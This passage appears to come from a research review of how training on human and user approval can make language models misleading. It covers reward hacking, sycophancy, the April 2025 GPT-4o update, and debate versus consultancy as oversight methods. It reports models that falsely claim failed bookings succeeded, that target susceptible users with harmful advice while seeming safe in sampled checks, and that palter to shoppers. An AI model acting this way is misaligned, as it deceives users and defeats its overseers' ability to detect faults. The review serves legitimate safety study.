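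Much also depends on the auditors' definition of reward hacking, which covers any run where the training score rises and correctness falls. By this definition, a two-point fall in accuracy counts as hacking and a one-point rise does not, though differences that small could be noise. According to the auditors' notes on their plots, the training score also rose in the ablation, while accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of that increase must therefore have come from something other than more correct answers, possibly tidier responses, more accurate quotation or more persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Nobody showed the arguments to human raters, so there is no way to tell which.

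The auditors also removed and restored both restrictions together, so they did not test the case where the policy has read the source and the evaluator has not. That case matters a great deal in practice. The policy could answer correctly, but training it on scores from an evaluator that can't check its answers would do little to encourage correct ones.

### What the audit did not repeat

Each run needed eight Nvidia A100 processors for about three days, and the auditors could do only one at a time on an academic budget. They did not retrain a policy on the task-specific reading score or on the programming task. They see no reason to expect a different outcome for the task-specific score, since that reward model had no access to the stories either. This inference is reasonable, but it does not extend to programming, where the score worked differently.

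The lack of a human study is the larger gap. The auditors reason that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, and Wen and colleagues describe the process the same way. But correctness can rise while the remaining errors become more convincing. The policy in the rerun still answered 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how persuasive those wrong answers were.

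If wrong answers in the rerun had become as persuasive as those in the 2024 experiment, raters would have accepted 46.7% of them before training and 70.2% afterwards. Because the share of answers that were wrong fell from 51% to 28%, raters would have accepted a wrong answer in about 24% of all cases before training and about 20% afterwards. A person relying on the policy would have slightly fewer false beliefs after training, but would catch a much smaller share of its mistakes. The rerun is compatible with this outcome and also with wrong answers becoming no more convincing.

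### The original authors' reply

In the LessWrong version, the original team responds that truncation, which shortened the stories, is common in popular training software, including TRLX, the library they used. They accept that the largest AI companies may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but say many others may not.

Truncation does happen, and a developer could make the same mistake without noticing. But anyone training a model to answer questions about documents would want the model to receive the text that contains the answers, because otherwise the training is largely wasted. The defence also concerns only how often developers cut inputs, whereas this experiment removed nine tenths of a typical story. The auditors add that Llama 3.1, which could have taken the full stories, had come out a couple of months before the paper.

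The team say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model. They wanted to imitate people who do not have time to check every answer against a long source, and they point to earlier studies in which the judge knew less than the AI adviser.

Their own raters do not fit that description well, since they could look up quotations in the passage. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment do not fit it closely either. They did not have the full story, but a tool marked which quotations were genuine, and in the debate versions a second AI argued for the other answer. The reward model had less information than either group. Giving it part of the passage, or a few chances to search the passage, would have imitated a hurried reader more closely.

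This mismatch makes the training less realistic but the human result more striking. The policy was trained on a score computed with no way to check its arguments, yet those arguments still persuaded people who could partly check them.

The remaining dispute is about the word "unintended". In the reply, the team say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, and they call the trained policy a model organism, a model that researchers build with a fault in order to study it. They say they never set out to elicit deception, and that a hackable score does not by itself make the resulting behaviour intentional.

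This is a fair account of their motives, but it is harder to reconcile with the paper, where Wen and colleagues say they study misleading behaviour that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". They contrast this with earlier work that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". A reward model that lacks, by design, the text it needs is not far from a brittle reward. For predicting how real systems will behave, what we call the setup matters less than how often reward models in real training lack the same kind of information, and neither side offers evidence about that.

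### How far the 2024 result stands

Papers have cited the experiment both before and after the audit. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), published before it, uses the Chatbot Arena figures to illustrate a "performance illusion" that it treats as inherent in standard RLHF. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, appeared some months after the audit and still cites the experiment as showing that RLHF can make outputs more convincing to people without making them more accurate. That statement remains true because it is only about what RLHF can do, but the claim about standard RLHF in *The Policy Cliff* now needs other support.

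As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the human study with repaired training. The nearest later test uses an AI judge instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems. A weaker model acted as the judge, and both models could see the whole problem. Correctness improved at first, then fell as training continued, while the judge's approval kept rising. Approval can therefore rise while correctness falls even when the inputs are not cut. The experiment did not test whether people would have accepted the wrong solutions.

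In the 2024 reading task, neither the policy nor the reward model had access to the facts, so training could improve little except the argument. Arguments for wrong answers became much more convincing to people who could consult the source. The audit gives no reason to doubt those ratings, but it undermines the comparison with correctness, which had almost no room to rise. The result is most relevant to tasks where nobody has access to the facts when the judgment is made, such as rating a plan before anyone can see its consequences.

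The programming task is better evidence that training can favour persuasion when correct outputs are available. Its weaknesses are the small number of raters and the all-or-nothing standard of correctness.

The experiment is now much weaker evidence about RLHF with evaluators who can see the relevant material. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say that such training has already produced misleading models in deployed products, though with feedback from users rather than paid annotators. They object to using this experiment to judge how strong the effect is in ordinary training. They believe that its flaws significantly inflated the reported effects, but they give no corrected figure, and producing one would take a new study with human raters.

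## Training on the approval of users

Paid raters judge answers to questions that someone else asked. Chatbot companies also collect ratings from the users who asked the questions, usually as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. These ratings cost the companies almost nothing and come from their own customers.

A user's message often reveals what the user believes or hopes, so a policy can fit its reply to the person who will score it. When paid raters do the scoring, the policy usually has no information about the individual rater and has to learn replies that raters in general score highly. Users also tend to rate a reply before they have acted on it.

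A policy can win a user's approval by agreeing with the user's existing mistake, which researchers call sycophancy, or by convincing the user of something new that is false. The 2024 experiment with human raters concerned the second behavior, since the raters had stated no view for the policy to agree with. Studies of user feedback cover both, and evidence that a policy does one is often weak evidence that it does the other.

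### Simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on the approval of simulated users. The main model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been safety-trained. In most tasks, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 130,000 opening situations so that the trained model could not succeed by memorizing a few.

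The researchers trained the policy with a repeated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad, without side-by-side comparisons. In each round, the policy generated new conversations, and the researchers labelled the top-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then updated the policy on those. They never instructed the policy to mislead anyone, and it could find better-scoring replies only through random variation in its own output. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

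In the therapy task, the policy learned to encourage users to give in to temptations they described, such as drugs, gambling or theft. In the politics task, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme. Both are cases of sycophancy. In a third task, users were undecided about something risky, such as trying online gambling. The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This is persuasion, but the researchers admit that their simulation was unrealistic in making users enjoy the harmful choice and give higher ratings afterwards.

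The booking task gives the clearest evidence about correctness, because a booking either goes through or it doesn't. The policy tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event with a software tool, which returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give low ratings to replies that mentioned the error. The policy learned to report that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to talk the user out of the plan, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A false report of success wins approval because the user believes it when giving the rating and finds out only later.

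Every booking in this task failed, so the policy could never earn approval by completing one. As in the 2024 reading task, the training left little room for correctness to improve. But the policy could always reply honestly, and at first it did. The experiment therefore shows that training on approval can make a model less honest when users dislike the truth, though it did not measure how often a policy would lie if most of its bookings succeeded.

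Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour also rose in those models.

### Targeting a susceptible minority

In the first version of the therapy task, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. Many real users would prefer good advice, so the researchers divided the simulated users into a susceptible group, who rewarded encouragement, and a group who rewarded good advice. Notes at the start of each conversation described the user's character. Susceptible users might be gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the others made their own decisions.

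Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave well with the rest. In an example from a run with 10% susceptible users, the researchers gave the model two versions of a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. The versions differed only in their character notes. The model told the version described as dependent to take a small dose. It congratulated the other on staying clean and offered to help him get through the week without the drug.

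A policy that could not distinguish between users would lose approval from 98% of them to gain it from 2%. Once it can distinguish between them, it can give harmful replies to the susceptible users without losing approval from the rest. The cue it uses can be unrelated to gullibility. In a further test with equal numbers of each group, the notes differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the policy learned the pattern even faster. In another test, the opening messages were identical, so the policy had to infer the difference during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

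Companies could miss this problem when they check their models. In a random sample of the 2% model's conversations, almost all would be harmless, and average user satisfaction would look excellent.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that the simulated users don't have to resemble most people, because it is enough if a small share of real users reward harmful replies. That argument supports the claim that the incentive exists, but it gives little indication of how strongly real training would respond to it. In the simulation, a consistent rater scored every reply. Real users rate few replies, and for all sorts of reasons, which would probably make a pattern among 2% of them much harder to learn.

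### Safeguards that failed or backfired

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have become more confident in a model that was still harmful.

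They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked well in every task. In the booking task, filtering stopped the policy from claiming false successes, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking instead. The filter missed much of this, although its instructions stated that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

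In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful, apparently by learning from borderline cases that the filter had let through. A filter can therefore judge single conversations well and still let through enough slightly bad ones for repeated training to make the policy harmful.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed little change after training. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the starting model. The tests did not contain the situations that bring out the harmful habits. These habits did spread beyond the situations where a model learned them, since the model trained to give advice on risky choices also lied about bookings. Asking a trained model to reason privately before replying rarely helped, and it usually justified the harmful reply as good for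 the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

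OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an updated model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a signal to a weighted sum reduces the influence of the others, even if they are unchanged.

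Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version in a trial. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

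The trial could not have been a good check on the new reward, because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If thumbs ratings favour agreeable replies, a model trained on them should also do well in a trial that uses them. The expert testers were the only check that did not depend on users' approval or on a test written in advance, and they were the ones who noticed a problem.

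The episode involved real users and an ordinary commercial aim rather than a laboratory setup, but it is weak evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes a training run without the thumbs signal or figures for how often the model endorsed false claims before and after. Such figures would be hard to produce because there is no answer key for whether a user is right to be angry with a sister or to leave a job. OpenAI mostly describes the model agreeing with what users already felt, although it also describes the model urging people to act impulsively, which goes further.

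*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a product trial at another company that shows a milder form of the same trade-off. The company used a reward model that predicted whether a user would leave a "Love" reaction on a message. The paper reports that giving this reward a moderate weight raised such reactions by 9.7% among real users, and a heavy weight raised them by 28%. The model trained with the heavy weight also began ending conversations for no good reason. The trial measured approval and not correctness, so it shows that training on user feedback can raise real users' approval, but not whether those users were misled.

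### How strongly people prefer agreement

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that language models tend to repeat users' stated views, with some evidence that RLHF contributes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for a cause in a public set of human comparisons of replies. They found that, other things being equal, people tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs.

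Newer measurements suggest that the preference for agreeable replies is modest on average and depends on who is judging. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far replies in three datasets agreed with the user and, separately, whether the user's claim was valid. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

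| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers acting as users) | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because people should prefer a reply that confirms a true claim. The Chatbot Arena figure is worrying, though. Visitors there vote on replies to their own prompts, and they favoured agreement with their own invalid claims about moral or personal matters far more than annotators did in the other two datasets.

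This fits a conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that people who judge replies to their own prompts share any mistake in the prompt, so a reply that repeats the mistake looks right to them. A separate rater may not share it. If the conjecture is right, feedback from users should produce more sycophancy than feedback from independent raters. The comparison between datasets is not a clean test of this, because the datasets also differ in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the replies.

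The same paper works out what training does with such a preference. For a given prompt, let *r* be the reward of a reply and β the strength of the optimization. In the idealized case,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(βr) over agreeing replies) / (average of e^(βr) over correcting replies).

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and β times the reward advantage of agreeing is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by 2.7, so the model agrees about 40% of the time. If correcting the user had the same advantage instead, agreement would fall to about 8%. A model that started out agreeing only 1% of the time would reach 2.7%, so a model that is already confident of the facts is partly protected from this effect.

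Predicting whether training will favor agreement or correction requires knowing how strongly people prefer a reply, not just which reply they prefer. The standard reward model adds up log-odds, so strong preferences count for more than mild ones. If people choose agreement 60% of the time in one comparison, that contributes 0.41. If they choose correction 95% of the time in another, that contributes −2.94, which outweighs seven comparisons like the first.

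When a user's mistaken belief was added to factual questions, public reward models gave a higher average reward to replies that agreed with the belief on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made replies more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Training on preferences can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the mix of questions and raters.

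Evidence from complete training pipelines is mixed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and measure, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had trained on general text and example conversations. The largest later rise, 11.7 points on a test of opinions, came in a stage that rewarded one of the models for answers a program could check.

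These results count against the common claim that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy. They don't rule out preferences as a source, because AI models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example conversations. Yang and colleagues also did not test training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product, where Chatbot Arena's figures suggest the pull towards agreement could be stronger.

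Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a question, and the rate of unwarranted agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. Products that remember their users routinely give models this kind of information.

### False claims to shoppers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shopping assistant to test whether training on approval makes models invent falsehoods the user never believed. None of the work on agreement shows that it does. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

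In each scenario a shopper wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with a particular type of screen. The shopper could see only the prices, while the assistant had a list of features. Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product and varied the list, so that the feature was present, absent or not specified. They then compared models before and after RLHF that had rewarded immediate user satisfaction. For the Llama-3-8B model, the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

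| What the assistant's list showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The last two rows show how often the assistant made an unsupported or false claim. They are not false positive rates, because they don't measure how often shoppers believed such a claim. With equal numbers of the three kinds of scenario, the share of replies that matched the assistant's information, a measure of correctness, fell from about 71% before training to 44% afterwards. When the assistant claimed that a product had the feature, its list confirmed this 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. Meanwhile, the share of replies with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, which Liang and colleagues describe as a 48% increase.

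A model might make more false claims because training has damaged its grasp of the facts. To check, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about each statement and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They compared this with what it told the shopper, coded as 1 for a claim that the statement was true and 0 for a claim that it was false. Their Bullshit Index is

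index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. A model that consistently lied would also score 0, because its claims would reliably contradict its beliefs, so researchers have to check the sign of the correlation separately. After RLHF the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The model's multiple-choice answers had not deteriorated in the same way as its claims. It had mostly stopped using the information when talking to shoppers. The "belief" here is only a probability on a test question, but that is enough to distinguish a model that has lost the information from one that has it but does not use it.

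Many of the misleading replies contained no outright falsehood. In one example, a shopper insisted on an OLED screen, but the list gave no screen type for two of the three televisions. Before training, the assistant explained this. Afterwards, it said those two could offer deeper blacks and more vivid colours, which suggests an OLED screen without claiming one. Liang and colleagues class this reply as empty rhetoric, which sounds persuasive but has little substance. They separately count paltering, which misleads through literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. They estimated how much each type of misleading language reduced the value shoppers got from their purchases, holding the other types fixed. After training, the loss linked to paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss linked to unsupported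 claims stayed about the same. Paltering did the most damage, and a filter that looks only for false statements would miss it.

The shoppers wanted something but held no mistaken belief, so this is clear evidence of new errors, not of sycophancy. It comes from small models in an artificial shop, where the cheapest product often lacked what the shopper wanted, so honest answers were often disappointing.

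The models came from earlier work by the same group, which also tested a remedy. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators gave feedback after seeing a simulation of the advice's consequences, such as whether the purchased product had the feature. Models trained on this later feedback gave users better outcomes than models trained on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high, including in experiments with people. Much of the problem in the shopping task therefore came from when people gave their ratings. The remedy depends on simulating the consequences accurately, which is easy for a question about a television's screen but hard for advice whose effects take years to appear.

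Consequences may play the same role in ratings of real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in conversations that might distort a user's view of reality, impair their judgment or weaken their control over their own actions. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. Ratings were also above average when a user's view of reality appeared to have become distorted, but well below average when the distortion appeared to have reached their value judgments or actions. One possible explanation is that people who have acted on bad advice can see the results, while people who have only come to believe something false have no reason to complain.

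## One adviser or two: selecting for persuasive arguments

Training a model on people's ratings can change both its answers and how it argues for them. To separate these effects, some researchers tell an AI adviser which answer to defend, the right one in half the cases and the wrong one in the other half, and then select its arguments for persuasiveness. Correctness stays at 50%, so any rise in approval must come from the arguments. The experiment shows whether selection helps arguments for right answers or for wrong ones more.

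The best-known test of this kind, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), found that selecting for persuasive arguments lowered the judge's accuracy when there was one adviser and raised it when two argued against each other. Later studies have often found that judges do better with two advisers than with one, but they have given less support to the claim that selecting for persuasiveness favours the truth.

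### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for its assigned answer to a judge who knows less and can ask it questions. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's case. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers later introduced consultancy as a baseline, and one of them recalls in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that they hired half of New York University's debate team to play the advisers. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy.

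Consultancy also resembles everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge.

Khan and colleagues used hard questions from QuALITY, the reading dataset also used in the 2024 experiment with human raters. Each question came with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The advisers could read the whole science-fiction story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the advisers' arguments. A tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the story word for word, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

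Both designs ran for three rounds and allowed 900 words in total, so a consultant had 300 words per round and each debater had 150. The researchers ran every consultancy question once for each answer, which gave the judge the same even odds as in a debate.

To make advisers more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-N selection. A copy of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, without access to the story or an answer key, picked the most convincing version of each argument.

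With GPT-4-Turbo as the adviser and N = 16, judges chose the right answer this often:

| Judge | No adviser | One adviser | Two advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging without the story or an adviser and judging with the story. The figures for people with advisers come from 953 verdicts by 21 people on 47 questions. Their 60% score without an adviser comes from a separate test with 480 verdicts on 24 questions. Khan and colleagues had recruited 30 people and kept those who agreed with the others and explained their verdicts well, without checking who was most accurate.

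The researchers then read the transcripts behind every human mistake. In 74% of the consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and left out the ones that would have refuted it. Judges asked for contrary evidence and got none, which could also have meant that none existed. The policy in the 2024 experiment with human raters used real quotations in a similar way. In a debate, the other adviser can supply the missing passage. When judges were wrong after a debate, the cause in 67% of cases was that the adviser with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly.

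### Why selection had opposite effects

As N rose, consultants persuaded the AI judge more often whether they defended right or wrong answers, but those defending wrong answers gained more, and the judge's accuracy fell.

Some simple arithmetic links the two. Here the true and false positive rates are the shares of consultants with right and with wrong answers whom the judge believes. With equal numbers of each,

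accuracy = ½ + (true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2.

A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, the same as someone guessing. The AI judge's score of 54% means it believed right consultants only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For people, the difference was 56 points.

Approval in this design is the average of the two rates, and above 50% it limits accuracy. If consultants win 80% of the time, even a judge who believes every right consultant must also believe 60% of the wrong ones, so accuracy cannot exceed 70%. In general, the maximum accuracy is 150% minus approval. Selection that keeps raising approval must therefore lower accuracy eventually, whatever the arguments are like. Khan and colleagues added the end point, 100% approval and 50% accuracy, to their data before drawing their trend lines, so that point partly determines the slope.

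Khan and colleagues suggest that their models, which had been through RLHF, already argued well for right answers and badly for wrong ones. Selection therefore had more room to improve the wrong arguments, and may have favored deceptive approaches there. But wrong consultants can gain more percentage points, and accuracy can fall, even when selection helps both sides equally. Suppose a judge believes 90% of right consultants and 60% of wrong ones, and selection doubles the odds of being believed for both. The rates rise to about 95% and 75%, so right consultants gain 5 points, wrong ones gain 15, and accuracy drops from 65% to 60%. To show that selection particularly suits false arguments, researchers would have to compare changes in odds instead of percentages.

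A debate removes the ceiling because one adviser wins only when the other loses. The two win rates therefore always average 50%, however persuasive both become. When an adviser debates a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy is the win rate of the copy arguing for the right answer.

To find out how that win rate changes with skill, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters. These were four language models with different amounts of best-of-N selection or of revision in response to criticism. The researchers rated them on the Elo scale from chess, where

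chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

GPT-4-Turbo with N = 16 had an Elo rating 141 points above that of an unselected Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, which gives it a 69% chance of winning a match between them. The researchers also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing the right answer and the wrong one. Debaters did better with the right answer, and their advantage grew with their overall rating. Elo differences correspond to odds, so the 100% limit on win rates doesn't explain this growth. On 400 other questions, debates between copies of a higher-rated model led to more accurate verdicts.

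Verified quotations probably explain part of the advantage. Stronger debaters quoted more and did so more accurately, and a story usually contains better support for the right answer. The model that selected the arguments also gave arguments for the wrong answer lower ratings with each round, as the other side replied.

Most of the difference in persuasiveness lay between language models, so selection does not fully explain the debate trend. GPT-4-Turbo was the most persuasive, and it may also have been the best at finding evidence. Within both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, accuracy also rose with N, but GPT-4-Turbo's skill levelled off after N = 16. When a model other than the judge selected the arguments, accuracy was lower and less strongly linked to skill. In this setting, selecting for the judge's own preferences therefore worked better than selecting for another model's, which is the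 reverse of what usually happens when an optimizer exploits an evaluator.

### Whether the judge was too agreeable

One objection is that the AI judge's 8-point difference between right and wrong consultants may only show that the judge was agreeable. If a judge accepts nearly any adviser's answer, consultancy will look bad whatever the adviser does.

Several of Khan and colleagues' checks support the objection. Their AI judges sometimes believed quotations that the tool had marked as unverified, despite the instructions. In consultancies with more rounds of questions, the judge became less inclined to believe either kind of consultant, and its accuracy improved. The researchers suspect that asking more questions made it less deferential. A stronger judge model improved accuracy a lot in debate but hardly at all in consultancy.

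People were much less agreeable. Khan and colleagues attributed only 14% of human mistakes in consultancy to trusting a consultant too much when it had offered no plausible evidence. However, they measured the decline under selection with an AI judge, and their main test with people used advisers at a single level of selection, N = 16. The closest human test of selection's effect used 519 verdicts on two weaker advisers. People found these advisers less persuasive as consultants than GPT-4-Turbo, and were less accurate after debates that used them. That fits the upward trend for debate, but the models and questions also differed, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

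A toy experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, suggests how much difference a better judge could make. The judge had to classify a picture from 4 of its 36 squares. An adviser chose the squares to support a claim about what the picture showed, and the experimenters varied how hard it searched for squares that would sway the judge. They first trained a judge on randomly chosen squares, then stopped training it. As the adviser searched harder, its claims became less accurate on all six sets of images, by 3.1% to 22.8%, while the accuracy of claims in debate stayed about level.

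Then the experimenters trained judges on the squares that advisers chose, and consultancy worked about as well as debate. The frozen judge had mistakenly treated hand-picked evidence as a random sample. A judge that learned how advisers choose could correct for the selection, but it learned this from the true labels, which supervisors often won't have when an AI system knows more than they do. People can partly correct for one-sided evidence without such training, which may be why they coped better with consultants than the AI judge did.

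### Other tasks

When the judge can't read the story, the advisers are its only source of information, which may exaggerate what debate can do. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the designs on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Some tasks had a source text that only the advisers could read, while in others, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the advisers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the advisers, and the judges ranged from a small open model, Gemma 7B, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

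When the researchers assigned the sides, debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task. Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone gave more varied results:

- Where the source text was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but letting the judge read the text helped more.
- On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.
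- On questions with images, it made no significant difference.

Debate can therefore beat consultancy without improving on what the judge could work out alone. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because its adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Kenton and colleagues also found less support for the idea that greater persuasiveness helps the correct side more. Every debater did better arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, but this advantage grew only slightly with skill where the source text was hidden, and showed no clear trend elsewhere. Choosing the best of four arguments raised a debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. This selection was weaker than Khan and colleagues' best of 16, and the debater's own model chose the arguments, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. So far, there is little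 evidence outside reading tasks that selecting for persuasive debaters makes verdicts more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues' results don't show that it makes them less accurate.

### When the adviser chooses its answer

An ordinary chatbot defends the answer it considers most likely, which developers hope is right far more than half the time. To study this case, known as open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues kept only the transcripts in which the adviser was assigned the answer its model gave when asked directly. These answers were right for 88% of questions with a hidden source, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images.

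A judge who always agreed with these advisers would be right 88%, 84% and 71% of the time, so high accuracy doesn't show that a judge can detect mistakes. The judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong. A policy trained on such verdicts would therefore gain almost no approval by being right more often.

In the matching form of debate, a second adviser argued against the first one's choice. Judges then caught many more wrong answers, but they also rejected somewhat more right ones. On questions with a hidden source, accuracy was higher with one adviser, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might prefer open consultancy for those questions. However, the judge in a debate was better at telling right answers from wrong ones and would reward a policy more for being correct.

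In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let both advisers choose what to argue. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was right. An expanded account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics. The table shows how much the judge's balanced accuracy changed when a critic was added, compared with when the solver alone defended its solution. Balanced accuracy gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, as the consultancy formula does, so a judge that always agrees scores 50%.

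| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.3 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +13.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +6.3 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +5.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | +2.3 (not significant) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.1 (not significant) |
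| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.7 (not significant) |

On code and logic, the improvement came mostly from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Where the critic helped, it lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for this. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarizing them. In each of their first five pairings, both conditions held or both failed, so the data can't show which matters more. The gpt-oss judge shows how the second condition can fail. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one.

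Even the better judges may have deferred to the critic more than they checked its arguments. In one of the successful pairings, the judge's success rate was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Harder questions must explain some of that difference, but the researchers suspect that the judge often accepted the critic's answer without checking it. A judge that mostly copies a well-informed critic will be accurate as long as the critic is honest, but critics might become less honest if developers started rewarding them for persuading the judge.

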